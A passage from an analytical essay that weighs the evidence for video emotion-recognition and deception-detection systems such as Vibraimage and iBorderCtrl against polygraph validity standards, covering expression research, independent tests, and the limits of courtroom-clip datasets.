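A developer could reply that written tests record what people consciously report, whereas Vibraimage registers what is unconscious. Minkin and Yana Nikolaenko, the company's chief psychologist, interpreted one of their own experiments this way, treating the gap between people's written answers and their head movements as a sign of what the system adds. But if agreement with other tests would confirm the system and disagreement would show that it had found something deeper, no result could count against it.

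Minkin's appeal to transparent equations also conflicts with what a senior manager at ELSYS Japan, a company affiliate that distributes the software, told Wright. The manager said the software's algorithms had been trained on data from about 100,000 people, including Soviet experiments on people exposed to cold. Minkin's publications do not mention these data, and the manager later wrote that the details had not been disclosed. Developers should be able to test any physiology the equations are based on, and outsiders need to know whose data, if any, were used to derive them and how anyone established what those people felt.

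#### Emotion or behaviour instead of lies

A more general defence is that video systems read emotion or behaviour and do not detect lies, so the polygraph's record is irrelevant to them. Developers cannot use this defence if their systems are meant to detect deception. Kühne and Paul note in *Gut Feelings and Algorithms* (2024), a study of security work at German airports, that AVATAR stands for "Automated Virtual Agents for Truth Assessments in Real-time" and that the European iBorderCtrl project developed what it called an automated deception detection system. South Korean police forces have also worked with universities on Vibraimage as a contactless alternative to the polygraph.

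The defence suits crowd screening better. Popular Science's *Inside Russia’s Ridiculous Sochi Security Scanner* repeats a description of Vibraimage as a system that finds an unremarkable-looking person whose "agitated mental state signals an imminent threat". This task doesn't involve detecting lies, but it still requires inferring agitation from the body and a threat from the agitation, and both inferences need evidence. A developer who switches from detecting lies to detecting emotions still needs a ground truth, though a different one.

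The company's claims about the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi show the problem with not defining what a system is meant to detect. According to Biometric Update's *Shake your head all you want*, the company's marketing states that 1,000 inspectors there analysed 3 million visitors a month with 95 per cent accuracy. Most of the people caught had unspecified contraband or were trying to get in without a ticket, and it is unclear whether the inspectors used Vibraimage to pick them out. Someone without a ticket is not an imminent threat. The US Department of Energy's polygraph examiners likewise substituted a different target for the one they were meant to detect.

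The case for lighter treatment is stronger for software that reports visible behaviour, because an operator can check its alerts against the footage. Oswald and colleagues would still class live detection of violent behaviour as high-risk. They predict that a regulator would refuse emotion detection, but they do not predict the same for detection of violent behaviour.

#### A flag only refers someone to a person

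Defenders of screening can also argue that a human makes the decision after a flag. A false flag might then mean a five-minute conversation for a traveller, which is far less serious than a false conviction. American agencies have used polygraph screening in a similar way. The National Research Council found that several of them investigated a modest number of employees further and eventually judged very few to have lied about a serious security matter. Doctors also accept a cheap and rather inaccurate first test when a better one follows. The council's committee thought that screening in stages might help identify security risks too, although it found no serious research on this.

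The comparison with medicine holds only if the second test is better than the first and independent of it. A guard who questions a flagged traveller already knows about the flag. Oswald and colleagues cite research by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray on police use of live facial recognition, in which officers who disagreed about a match mostly ended up confirming the computer's decision and trying to apprehend the person. Those officers could compare two faces, but a guard responding to an alert for hostile intent has nothing to compare and may mistake the traveller's nervousness at being stopped for confirmation.

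Operators also do not always treat a flag as only a referral. Wright reports that Japanese security staff have used Vibraimage-based software to detect suspicious people at major events, where staff may refuse them entry or detain them. Chinese police have used it to choose people for questioning and detention.

If a flag really leads only to a short conversation, an agency can justify tolerating more false flags than a court could. But the agency still has to know how many to expect, so it must measure the system's accuracy even if it can accept a lower level.

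#### Accuracy without a theory

Developers of machine learning systems usually test them on held-out data, meaning labelled examples kept out of training. On this approach, good performance on new examples is enough to validate a model, and nobody needs to explain why a given facial movement reveals a given state. Philosophers have made a related argument about trust in AI generally. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that requiring full transparency from AI before trusting its outputs may be "unusually (and potentially overly) demanding", though the paper is about scientific research, not security.

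Peters's point deserves some weight because the polygraph criteria do not require anyone to understand a model's internal workings. A system that nobody fully understands could meet most of the criteria if independent trials were good enough, so opacity alone is not a reason to reject it.

But the polygraph has always relied on accuracy without theory, since the evidence for its validity comes mainly from what the National Research Council called "atheoretical, empirical studies" of how well scores match the truth. The committee's objection was that such accuracy may not hold outside the conditions of the trials. Held-out clips usually come from the same recordings as the training clips, so they share the same cameras and tasks, and often the same kinds of participants. Testing on them shows that the model has not simply memorised its examples, but not how it will perform in an airport, where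 there is seldom a chance to check a surprising output with another experiment, as scientists usually do.

#### Better than a guard

Perhaps the most practical argument is that border police and airport staff already judge travellers by their appearance and manner, and nobody validates their hunches. Kühne and Paul quote the sociologist Jörg Potthast, who asked in 2011 whether visual search by machines would not be "more democratic" than search by operators who may follow racist stereotypes of a dangerous person. A machine applies the same rule to everyone, and developers can examine and correct that rule more easily than they can change a guard's prejudices.

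Kühne and Paul dispute this. Before a machine can apply a rule, people must decide which signs count as suspicious and which recordings count as examples of them, and these decisions can carry the old stereotypes into the software. The human work they studied also depends on the situation, whereas the automated procedure fixes its signs in advance.

Still, the argument is right to compare the camera with the guard it assists. The camera does not have to be perfect if it is fairer and more accurate than the guard. The incremental validity criterion already covers this comparison, which requires a trial of guards working with and without the system. Guards may not be hard to outperform, since American government reviewers found the Transportation Security Administration's own behaviour-spotting programme ineffective.

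### Deterrence and the inert machine

The argument from deterrence does not depend on accuracy. Someone planning an attack may stay away from a stadium that has cameras meant to read emotions, whether or not they work. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph testing may deter misconduct, draw out admissions and reassure the public, and that deterrence and admissions might justify using it for security screening. These effects are likely if people believe that the test will probably catch a deceptive person and that a bad result will have serious consequences for them.

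But these effects do not show that a test is valid. The committee's example was the "bogus pipeline", an interrogation using an inert machine that the examinee believes is a polygraph. The committee found no evidence that people confess more readily with a real polygraph than with the inert machine. The two may still differ, because the committee found no direct scientific evidence on the polygraph's usefulness, only anecdotes. But an agency that cites confessions in favour of the polygraph has not shown that the sensors helped produce them.

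The same comparison is awkward for video screening. A dummy camera and a convincing sign might deter people as well as working software does, and they would never flag an innocent person. A defender might answer that people stop fearing a threat that nobody carries out, and the committee thought the polygraph would deter much less if everyone knew that nobody failed. But random checks could preserve some of the threat, and they would spread the burden evenly. Deterrence is therefore a reason to tell people that guards may stop them, but it does not justify stopping the people the software selects without evidence that it selects better than chance.

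A further problem with covert video is that people cannot respond to a system they don't know about. In its *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the British campaign group Big Brother Watch describes trials it uncovered at eight railway stations between 2022 and 2024, in which Amazon's software analysed passengers' age, gender and emotions through CCTV cameras. The trials can't have deterred passengers who didn't know about them. Covert filming doesn't elicit admissions either, since nobody is asking questions. An admission could come only after a stop, if a guard told the person that the system had flagged them, and a guard could say the same with a machine that did nothing.

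An agency can be open about the system in general while hiding where and when it operates. In Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design, inmates would know about the watchtower but not whether anyone was watching them at a given moment. Big Brother Watch quotes the British Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, as wanting to use AI and technology to achieve what Bentham attempted, so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". Such partial secrecy could deter people. The National Research Council thought that some ambiguity about the threshold made polygraph screening a stronger deterrent.

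It would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. The European Union's AI Act warns that live biometric identification in public may create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from exercising freedoms such as assembly. A demonstrator who believes that cameras can detect anger has a similar reason to stay at home, even if the belief is false.

Belief in an inaccurate test can also mislead the people who run it. The National Research Council worried less about deceiving examinees than about officials becoming overconfident, since they might relax other precautions once employees had passed. The equivalent risk at a stadium is that guards watch the crowd less closely because the software has raised no alert. The Council also expected that evidence against a technique would eventually make it less useful. An agency that relies on the public's belief in a system therefore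 has a reason not to publish the trials that would show whether it works.

### Wrong even if it works

Some critics would oppose emotion recognition even if it were accurate. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Leiden University, considers "fully functional" systems that reliably infer what people feel. She grants that they do not exist yet, but thinks that progress justifies asking about them now. Early software learned from still photographs, many of them showing posed expressions. Newer systems combine signals such as facial expression, tone of voice and heart activity, and developers increasingly train them on recordings of spontaneous behaviour. According to Prégent, the AI Act's main justifications for limiting emotion recognition are technical unreliability and the handling of data. The first justification weakens as the systems improve.

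Her own argument is that controlling the emotions we show has value. Leiden University (2026) gives her example of a public apology. A person who has to apologise repeatedly cannot relive the emotion each time, but the apology still means something because it is also a social ritual in which the speaker acknowledges what happened, takes responsibility and explains what will happen next. A system that accurately reported a lack of remorse might still damage the practice if listeners came to trust the reading over the words. In a paper on regulation, Prégent (2026) therefore proposes protecting such practices from "excessive affective legibility", or feelings that are too easy for others to read. A traveller who keeps a calm face at passport control while frightened or grieving exercises the same kind of control.

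Legal writers object that emotion recognition could intrude on the mind. PYMNTS, a business news site, summarises a paper by Georgios Bouchagiar on police systems that infer states no human observer could see, including some the person is not yet conscious of. Bouchagiar argues that these systems could extend surveillance from observable behaviour to unconscious thoughts and emotions, threatening autonomy and dignity as well as privacy. Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* similarly argues that the threat extends beyond privacy to the mind.

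A proposal by Vibraimage's promoters shows why accuracy might not help. Wright quotes Minkin and Nikolaenko as suggesting that the method could test people's loyalty to a state or a company, and that such a test might one day be part of a visa application. They describe loyalty to the values of the state as "the same characteristic of a person as fingerprints". If the test worked perfectly, a government could turn people away for opinions they had never expressed. On this objection, a more accurate test is worse, because errors would at least give some of those people a chance of getting in.

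Big Brother Watch objects on both scientific and rights grounds. It says developers of inferential systems often rely on pseudo-scientific assumptions, an objection that better evidence could remove. It also argues that police in Britain cannot normally require people to identify themselves unless they suspect them of an offence, and that live facial recognition reverses this protection by checking everyone. It thinks other live biometric systems in public places may raise the same concerns, because they can operate without people's knowledge or consent. Greater accuracy would not remove this second objection.

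Whether accuracy matters to the legal objection depends partly on which right is at stake. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. Courts therefore weigh what a measure achieves against the harm it does, and an inaccurate tool achieves little. JUSTICE includes accuracy among the factors for assessing an intrusion, alongside the availability of less intrusive alternatives and the number of people affected. The Convention also allows limits on how people manifest a religion or belief, but not on thought itself. A very accurate emotion recognition system used against a grave danger might therefore be lawful if it interferes only with private life, but if it interferes with thought, neither its accuracy nor the danger may be able to justify it.

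### Whether the objection condemns ordinary observation

One reply to the privacy objection is that it is too broad. People read one another's feelings all the time without asking permission. A customs officer notices that a traveller is sweating, and a police officer sees that a man outside a pub is about to lose his temper. Kühne and Paul describe border police interviewing and observing travellers at German airports to find out their intentions, and security screeners watching for signs of a threat. They conclude that the human and automated methods both assume that harmful intent shows on the body. If inferring a state of mind from the body violates freedom of thought, the officers' work seems to violate it too.

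The reply succeeds against the broadest version of the objection. Inferring what a stranger feels from a face in plain view cannot be wrong in itself, and it would be hard to condemn a program just for doing this if it reported only what an attentive guard would notice.

This argument is less convincing when applied to systems that measure what no guard could notice. People in public can expect others to see a frown, and can decide to hide it, but they cannot expect a stranger to measure their pulse from the colour of their cheeks or to track head movements too small to see. Hardly anyone could control these signals. Bouchagiar's concern about humanly invisible states applies to these systems in particular. Vibraimage is intrusive because it gives results "neither by the opinions of the surrounding people nor by self-assessment", which its promoters advertise as a feature. When Wright tried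 the system in Tokyo and scored slightly above the normal range for aggression, the company's director said that Wright was potentially a very aggressive person and probably did not know it.

Scale also matters. A guard can watch a few people at a time and forgets most of them, while software can score everyone who passes and keep the scores. A society may accept occasional observation by officers but refuse continuous assessment of the whole population, just as it accepts a neighbour seeing someone leave home but not keeping a log.

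Consent separates the polygraph from most video screening. A polygraph examinee has to agree to the test, although a job applicant may have little real choice. Someone crossing a station concourse has not agreed to be screened. AVATAR and iBorderCtrl fall in between, because travellers may be unable to cross the border if they decline. The privacy objection is therefore strongest against covert measurement of invisible signals and weakest against an announced system that reports visible behaviour.

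### The questions on which the views part

People who would apply the polygraph criteria to video and people who would not disagree mostly about facts, such as whether faces and bodies give consistent signs of deception or aggression, and whether accuracy measured on one set of recordings holds for other people in other places. The claim that a flag is harmless depends on how many innocent people the system flags for each real threat and how often guards overrule it. The deterrence argument depends on whether people who know about the cameras change their plans, and whether dummy cameras would deter them just as well. Trials could answer most of these questions. A system with good enough results would satisfy Oswald and colleagues' demand for valid science, but its operator would still have to show that each use was proportionate.

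Such results would not answer Prégent's objection, which raises legal and moral questions that no trial can settle. Legislatures and courts have to decide whether drawing conclusions about someone's mind from video counts as ordinary observation, an interference with private life or an intrusion on thought. They also have to decide whether a flag alone can ever justify a stop, or whether, as JUSTICE proposes, the law should require reasonable suspicion tied to the particular deployment. Finally, they have to decide who carries the burden of proof. Oswald and colleagues would make these activities an offence unless the operator had met the legal requirements in advance. Without such a rule, a person the system flags may have to show that it does not work, usually without access to the software or any record of its errors.

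## Whether face and body signals indicate deception or aggression

A video system that flags people for deception or aggression depends on a link between a mental state, such as fear of being caught, and a visible sign of it.

The polygraph has an easier task than video emotion recognition because its sensors touch the body, so arousal does not have to show on the face. The examiner also knows which question came just before each reaction. Even so, the National Research Council's 2003 committee considered the theory behind the polygraph weak, and the developer of a video system that relies on arousal must also show that the arousal is visible.

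Cameras can now record more than the pulse. *Non Contact Imaging During Psychological Stress* (2020) describes filming spontaneous changes in blood vessel tone, which once required contact sensors. Filming also avoids uncomfortable sensors, which may themselves alter a person's physiological state. But better measurement does not strengthen the link between lying and arousal. The National Research Council pointed out that even measures closer to the physiology of arousal may not match psychological states any better.

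The committee's example was a heat-sensitive camera. In 2001 the US Defense Department's polygraph institute and outside researchers tested 30 army trainees about a mock crime and dropped five for being uncooperative or other problem behaviour. The outside researchers reported that the camera correctly identified 6 of 8 liars and cleared 11 of 12 truthful people, while the polygraph cleared 8 of the 12. These results covered only 20 of the remaining 25 trainees, and the researchers did not explain how they had chosen them. The institute calculated an accuracy index of 0.70 for the camera, 0.88 for the polygraph and 0.92 for the two together. The study was so small that the gain from adding the camera could easily be luck, and the committee found no acceptable evidence for using facial heat to detect lies.

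### Cues to deception

In the meta-analysis *Cues to Deception* (2003), DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues to lying, including behaviours that many people associate with liars, such as avoiding eye contact and fidgeting. Liars were on average somewhat more tense than truth-tellers, and their accounts were less forthcoming and less convincing. Many other behaviours had little or no connection with lying.

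The typical difference between liars and truth-tellers was about a tenth of a standard deviation. If a behaviour follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a difference of that size gives an accuracy index of about 0.53, barely above chance, so a single such cue is almost useless for judging one person.

The National Research Council, which had early versions of the meta-analysis, concluded that no pattern of facial or body movement generally signals deception. Avoiding eye contact was not reliably linked to deception. The more consistent cues were a tense or high-pitched voice and certain features of language, such as how directly people express themselves. A surveillance camera without a microphone does not record any of these cues.

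Luke argued in *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019) that even the published differences between liars and truth-tellers may be greatly exaggerated. Researchers have tested many cues in only a few small studies each. Small studies often produce large differences by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those than null results. Luke's simulations suggested that readers of this literature cannot tell which cues are real. This is a reason to distrust a product built around a few cues from the older studies, though it doesn't prove that liars show no signs of deception.

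However, DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues to deception when people were motivated to succeed and when the lies concerned wrongdoing. The National Research Council reasoned that, if this is right, judgements based on demeanour should be more accurate in real investigations than in most experiments.

The committee's most favourable results came from the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues, who gave people fairly strong reasons to lie well. Participants lied or told the truth about an emotion they were feeling, a strongly held belief, or whether they had taken some money. Those lying about emotions believed their career success was at stake, while the others stood to gain $100. The researchers threatened to take money from anyone they judged to be lying, truthful or not, and to shut them in a dark room.

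For the lies about emotions, an index combined precise measurements of facial movement with voice pitch and one body movement. It could not classify about a third of the liars, but it correctly identified 86 per cent of the rest, or 58 per cent of all the liars. Facial measurements alone had a hit rate of 75 per cent for lies about beliefs and 70 per cent for lies about the money. The committee reported no false positive rates with these figures, so they cannot be converted into an accuracy index. It still took them as a sign that the right measures could do better than chance in fairly realistic situations.

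At the time, people had to code facial movements by hand, and the committee expected software to take over. Free toolkits such as OpenFace 3.0 now do much of this work, but faster coding does not show whether an index like Ekman's works on new people.

The committee thought that useful demeanour measures were possible and worth looking for. It expected them to work best when the lie matters personally to the liar, the stakes are high, and the liar knows the statement is false and has had no chance to rehearse. A border interview with unexpected questions might meet these conditions, although a smuggler has probably practised a cover story. Someone walking across a station concourse has made no statement, so the research on lying offers little support for flagging them.

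### Human judges and micro-expressions

Bond and DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), pooled the results of 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without special aids. Participants were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly identified 47 per cent of the lies (the sensitivity) and 61 per cent of the truths, which means a false positive rate of 39 per cent.

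These figures suggest that software could easily outperform an unaided guard at detecting deception, but also that a guard who checks the software's flags would do little better than guessing. According to the National Research Council, most observers' confidence in their judgements is unrelated to their accuracy, even among experienced police and security officers.

Some groups seemed to be exceptions. US Secret Service agents in one of Ekman's studies averaged 64 per cent accuracy, and about half scored 70 per cent or more. The committee accepted that a few experienced interviewers have real skill, but found attempts to turn it into a system disappointing. Bond and DePaulo later corrected the scores of many groups for chance variation and concluded that people differ very little in their ability to detect lies. An unusually good group's score may therefore be partly luck, which would leave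 developers with fewer expert judges to imitate.

Ekman's best-known explanation for how a face might show that someone is lying is the micro-expression, an expression of concealed emotion that lasts a fraction of a second. If micro-expressions reliably accompanied lies, software would have a clear advantage over a guard because it can examine every frame of video.

In *Reading Between the Lies* (2008), Porter and ten Brinke measured how often micro-expressions occur. They showed people disturbing, happy and neutral pictures, and asked them to respond with a genuine expression or to fake, hide or mask what they felt. They then examined 697 expressions across 104,550 video frames. Micro-expressions appeared in 2 per cent of the expressions and in about a fifth of the participants, and each was confined to the upper or lower half of the face. A system that relied on micro-expressions would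 miss most people who were concealing an emotion.

The same experiment gave some support to the broader idea of leakage. Every participant at some point showed an emotion that did not fit the intended expression, usually for longer than a micro-expression is supposed to last. Software could look for these mismatches. But the participants were disguising reactions to pictures, not lying about a crime, and people conceal feelings for many innocent reasons.

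Governments adopted the idea anyway. Wright notes that the US Transportation Security Administration used some of Ekman's techniques in a behaviour-spotting programme that cost $900 million from 2007 before official reviewers judged it ineffective. The iBorderCtrl project tried to automatically read the micro-expressions of migrants in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

### Whether a face shows what a person feels

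A developer can avoid relying on the weak evidence on lying by claiming only to detect emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the basis for that claim, concentrating on common emotions such as anger, fear and happiness. Wright summarises its three main criticisms as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability.

Reliability here means how regularly an emotion produces the expected expression, not whether a test gives the same result twice. If angry people often do not scowl, a scowl detector will miss them, so low reliability reduces sensitivity. Specificity depends on what else produces the expression. People also scowl when they are concentrating, confused or facing the sun, which produces false positives. Generalisability is whether the relationship between emotion and expression is the same across cultures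 and situations, which researchers had not documented well enough.

*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise to estimate how often each emotion occurs with its predicted expression. On a scale where 1 means always, the average was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The strength of the reported feeling and the strength of the expression correlated at 0.30 on average. Facial expressions therefore provide some information about emotion, but far too little to determine what one person feels.

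Basic-emotion researchers, who hold that some emotions have characteristic expressions in all cultures, reply that critics are attacking an old version of the theory. Keltner, Sauter and colleagues argued in 2019 that people express emotions through varying combinations of face, voice, posture and gaze. On this view, a study that looks for one fixed facial pattern per emotion will underestimate how much people communicate.

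Evidence from everyday life also supports their side. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to label expressions in 6 million online videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in particular settings, such as weddings or sporting events, and about 70 per cent of this pattern was shared across 12 world regions. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that expressions are arbitrary local habits.

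This evidence does much less to justify a flag. Cowen and colleagues related faces to situations and did not know what anyone in the videos felt. They had also trained their network on human raters' labels, so it detected what looked like anger or joy to those raters. A pattern that is clear across millions of videos can be nearly useless for judging one person, just like a small average difference between liars and truth-tellers. Both sides could accept that angry people scowl more often than calm people and still deny that a scowling traveller is probably angry. If basic-emotion researchers are right about combinations of signals, a system that films only the face also misses much of the evidence.

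### Four meanings of aggression

Vendors use "aggression" for at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| What the vendor claims to detect | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An aggressive act in progress, such as a punch | Footage in which independent viewers have marked every such act, to compare with the alerts |
| A felt emotion, such as anger now | A measure of anger that does not depend on the face or movement being scored |
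| A disposition, such as being prone to violence | Stable scores on different days, and records of how the person behaves over time |
| A future attack | Follow-up of everyone scored, including people whom the system did not flag |

An act in progress is the easiest thing to test for, because anyone can check the footage, but a developer may still end up detecting something simpler. In 2022 and 2023, Transport for London tested software on live CCTV at Willesden Green Underground station that was meant to detect aggression, among other things. WIRED reported in 2024, based on documents released under freedom of information law, that the trial had too few examples of aggressive behaviour to train the software, which instead gave an alert when someone raised their arms.

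Detecting raised arms can be sensible, but people also raise their arms to wave, stretch or put on a coat, and someone can shove or threaten another passenger with their arms down. A high score for detecting raised arms therefore does not show how many assaults the software would catch. Transport for London would need to count the assaults at the station, how many of them produced an alert, and how many alerts had nothing to do with violence.

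Anger is harder to verify than a punch because viewers can judge it only by how a person looks. Researchers can provoke anger in an experiment or ask people how they feel. Both methods are imperfect, but they provide evidence that doesn't come from the face.

Claims about disposition and future attacks require even more evidence. A passenger with no history of violence or intention of hurting anyone may be furious about a cancelled train, while someone who has planned an attack for months may be calm. The developer of an anger detector would therefore also have to show that attackers are usually angry beforehand and that few other people are.

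### Vibraimage

Vibraimage users have applied its aggression score to several of these meanings at once. The system measures head movements and not facial expressions, so the evidence about scowls does not count against it. Minkin, its developer, and Nikolai Nikolaenko, a medical professor, set out the theory in *Application of Vibraimage Technology and System for Analysis of Motor Activity* (2008). (Yana Nikolaenko, the company psychologist, is a different person.)

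The balance system, which includes organs in the inner ear, keeps the head upright by constantly correcting its position. According to Minkin and Nikolaenko, these corrections move the head by hundreds of microns several times a second. They propose that a person's emotional state alters these movements, and call this the vestibulo-emotional reflex. They cite Darwin, the Russian physiologist Ivan Sechenov and the biologist Konrad Lorenz in support, who they say held that measuring the amplitude and intensity of a person's reflex movements could show how aggressive that person was.

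These are reasons to run an experiment, but they cannot replace its results. Wright found that the 2008 paper introduces the reflex without evidence that it exists. For their physical model, Minkin and Nikolaenko cite an entry that Minkin co-wrote for an online "Encyclopedia of Human Thermodynamics".

#### What the camera measures

The program compares each pixel with the same pixel in the next frame. The amplitude score is the average size of the change:

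A = (|U₁ − U₂| + |U₂ − U₃| + …) / N

U is the pixel's signal in successive frames, and N is the number of comparisons. The frequency score is the camera's frame rate multiplied by the share of comparisons in which the pixel changed at all. At 15 frames a second, a pixel that changed in 60 of 150 comparisons would have a score of 15 × 60/150, or 6 hertz.

The formulas are simple enough to support Minkin's claim that his equations are transparent, at least at this stage. But they would give a pixel that grew steadily brighter in every frame a score of 15 hertz, even though nothing was vibrating. Flickering lights and electronic noise in the camera also change pixels, so the program must somehow separate these changes from movement.

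Filming conditions therefore matter. Minkin and Nikolaenko ask for an evenly lit face turned straight towards the camera and list a viewing distance of three metres. *Typical Mistakes of Vibraimage Technology Users*, a 2019 user guide, warns that poor conditions can make the results less accurate or completely unreliable, and that both the equipment and the operator's competence need checking. People in a crowd turn their heads, walk and pass through shadows, yet the company claims in marketing quoted by Biometric Update that it can detect "all human emotions" from ten seconds of ordinary surveillance video.

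Even if the camera measures the movements perfectly, their cause is hard to infer, as Minkin and Nikolaenko's own examples show. They present one abnormal pattern from a person with severe toothache and others from people with influenza or recovering from it. Pain and excitement both shift the movements towards higher frequencies. Minkin and Nikolaenko regard this sensitivity as an advantage because it might help doctors detect disease early, and they report promising preliminary results for Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis.

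If toothache, illness and anger all disturb the head's movements, a disturbance is poor evidence of anger, which is a serious weakness in a security system. Minkin and Nikolaenko accept that the real cause of an abnormal state is difficult to find, but argue that security staff do not need to know it, because the system need only pick out people in an abnormal state for closer examination. That is a much more modest claim than detecting aggression, and an agency that accepted it should tell its guards that a flagged person may simply be ill.

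#### From movements to suspicion

The software nevertheless reports separate scores for aggression, stress, tension and other states. The company's director called Wright potentially very aggressive based on a score of 52.4, when the normal range was 20 to 50.

The "suspect" score combines aggression, stress and tension, which the company has decided make a person suspicious. The software does not measure intent separately. A nervous flyer who is late and has just argued with a taxi driver could score highly on all three even if the program measured them correctly. To justify calling the score "suspect", the company would have to show that people with hostile plans have this combination more often than other stressed travellers do.

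Despite these gaps, the technology had many reported uses by 2020. Wright's list includes the 2014 and 2018 Winter Olympics, the 2018 football World Cup in Russia and major Russian airports. In Japan, the electronics company NEC used it to vet staff at nuclear power stations, and the security company ALSOK used it at the 2016 G7 summit. Chinese authorities had certified it for police use. Managers at the Japanese distributor said some psychiatrists used it to confirm diagnoses of depression.

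ELSYS Corp's *Modern Psychophysiology. The Vibraimage Technology* (2023), the proceedings of the developer's own conference, includes papers on still broader later uses, including security systems in Kazakhstan, selecting personnel for the Russian armed forces, and measuring people's moral characteristics and "sinful level". The more traits a company infers from the same kind of movement, the more it needs evidence that its scores distinguish between those traits.

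The system's wide use does not show that it is accurate, and the field results come mostly from people with an interest in it. Minkin and Nikolaenko state that preliminary tests at Pulkovo airport in St Petersburg, using a method prepared by an Interior Ministry institute, found an error probability of no more than 8 per cent in detecting potentially dangerous passengers. They do not explain how the testers knew which passengers were dangerous, and a single error figure does not separate dangerous people missed from innocent people flagged. Minkin's later accuracy paper compared versions of the same software, so it does not provide the missing information.

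The company's marketing claims about the Sochi Olympics do not fit well with a report that Japanese researchers cited. According to that report, the system flagged 5 to 15 of about 1,200 visitors a day, and nine in ten of those flagged had some problem. The researchers noted that only the vendor had reported such results. None of these figures shows how many people with the same problems the system missed.

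#### The independent test

Ōkubo, Tani and colleagues (2018) carried out the best independent check of the scores, reported in a Japanese paper whose title translates as *Evaluation of Pre-detection System for Suspicious Person by Correlation with Psychological Scales*. They gave 288 university students established questionnaires, then filmed each student for 30 seconds with Mental Checker, a Japanese product based on Vibraimage.

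The software's aggression score was almost unrelated to the students' own reports of anger. The correlation was 0.014, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The score's correlations with four questionnaire measures of aggressive disposition were all slightly negative. The software's tension score had a correlation of 0.06 with reported tension, and its extroversion score had a correlation of 0.08 with extroversion on a standard personality test.

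When Ōkubo and colleagues sent these results to the Russian developers, the developers replied that Vibraimage measures the unconscious. In response, the researchers ran a second study, testing 91 students with indirect measures, such as timed word-sorting tasks meant to reveal attitudes that people do not report. The software's aggression score had a correlation of 0.06 with an indirect test of aggression. None of the software's scores was significantly related to the indirect measure of current mood, where the researchers had expected the strongest relationship.

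The two studies produced 450 correlations between 15 software scores and 30 psychological measures. The published tables mark 21 of them as statistically significant, including one of 0.24 between the software's neuroticism score and an indirect test of anxiety. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about 22 significant correlations.

The result for anger is fairly firm. With 288 students, Ōkubo and colleagues would have been unlikely to find the correlation they did if the true one were much above 0.13. The second study was smaller, and its result is compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.27 between the aggression score and the indirect test. Indirect tests are also noisy, which makes a real relationship harder to detect.

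Neither study included anyone known to be planning harm, and probably few of the students were very angry while sitting for a camera. Ōkubo and colleagues also did not test whether the scores change when the same person becomes angry. The system might still pick out suspicious people in some unknown way, but its names for the scores are unsupported. An operator who sees a high "aggression" score has no good reason to think that the person is angry or aggressive.

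Minkin (2022), in *Vibraimage and Artificial Intelligence as Independent Branches of Cybernetics*, proposes judging all such technology by its probability of error, sensitivity and specificity instead of placing special restrictions on AI. The polygraph's critics have asked for much the same. But Minkin also explains that Vibraimage does not use AI to recognise emotions because there are no standard approaches to emotion. Nobody can calculate the sensitivity of an aggression score without an independent way to establish who is aggressive. A developer could avoid this problem by dropping the emotional labels and testing whether the software identifies people who later commit a defined act.

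## Whether accuracy reported for video deception detection holds in new settings

Unlike the makers of aggression scores, researchers working on deception have video clips labelled as showing a lie or the truth. They train software on most of the clips and measure how often it labels the rest correctly. Some have reported accuracies above 90 per cent.

A border agency needs reported accuracy to predict how well the software will work on other people, filmed elsewhere and lying about other things. It can do that only if the test clips differ from the training clips as much as the agency's footage would. Most of the highest scores come from one collection of clips, and the test clips drawn from it usually don't differ that much.

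### The courtroom clips

That collection is the Real-life Trial dataset, which Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues published in 2015 with *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data*. It has 121 clips, averaging 28 seconds, of 56 defendants and witnesses. Some come from famous trials, and others show exonerated prisoners or defendants on television crime programmes. Of the clips, 61 are labelled as lies and 60 as truthful. The dataset is attractive because the speakers had a great deal to lose. Şen, Yanikoglu and colleagues, who also used these clips, point out that laboratory volunteers may feel little emotion or motivation when they lie, so results from them may not carry over to real life.

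The labels come largely from trial outcomes. A defendant's statement counts as a lie if the court convicted, and as true after an acquittal or exoneration. These labels can be wrong because a jury decides whether the prosecution has proved a charge, and a guilty defendant can still tell the truth in a 28-second clip. Juries also convict innocent people, as the exonerated speakers in the collection show.

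The jurors had also watched the same faces. If they distrust people who look nervous, software trained on their verdicts may learn what makes a jury distrust someone rather than whether that person is lying. Polygraph field studies have a similar flaw, since the test result influences who confesses. *Can lies be faked?* (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022) describes the testimonies as verified by the police, which would reduce the problem wherever the police had evidence that did not depend on the speaker's manner.

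The collection is also small. If a program labels 75 per cent of the 121 clips correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 82 per cent. That range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the clips were independent, when many show the same person.

Camara and colleagues list 18 results that other researchers obtained on these clips from video alone, ranging from 57.4 to 100 per cent. They describe the method behind the 100 per cent result as "vague". When many teams adjust their software against the same 121 clips, some will do well by luck, and those teams have the most reason to publish. Selective publication also affects polygraph research, but a polygraph researcher cannot rerun the same examination with hundreds of different settings. Camara and colleagues made 44 training runs to find good settings for the courtroom clips, tested the best five combinations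 more thoroughly, and reported the best of those.

The researchers also dropped 11 clips, mostly because the speaker's face was hidden or blurred or because several people were in the foreground. This is reasonable in research, but a system used at an airport has to work with whatever footage the cameras record.

### What the software may have learned instead
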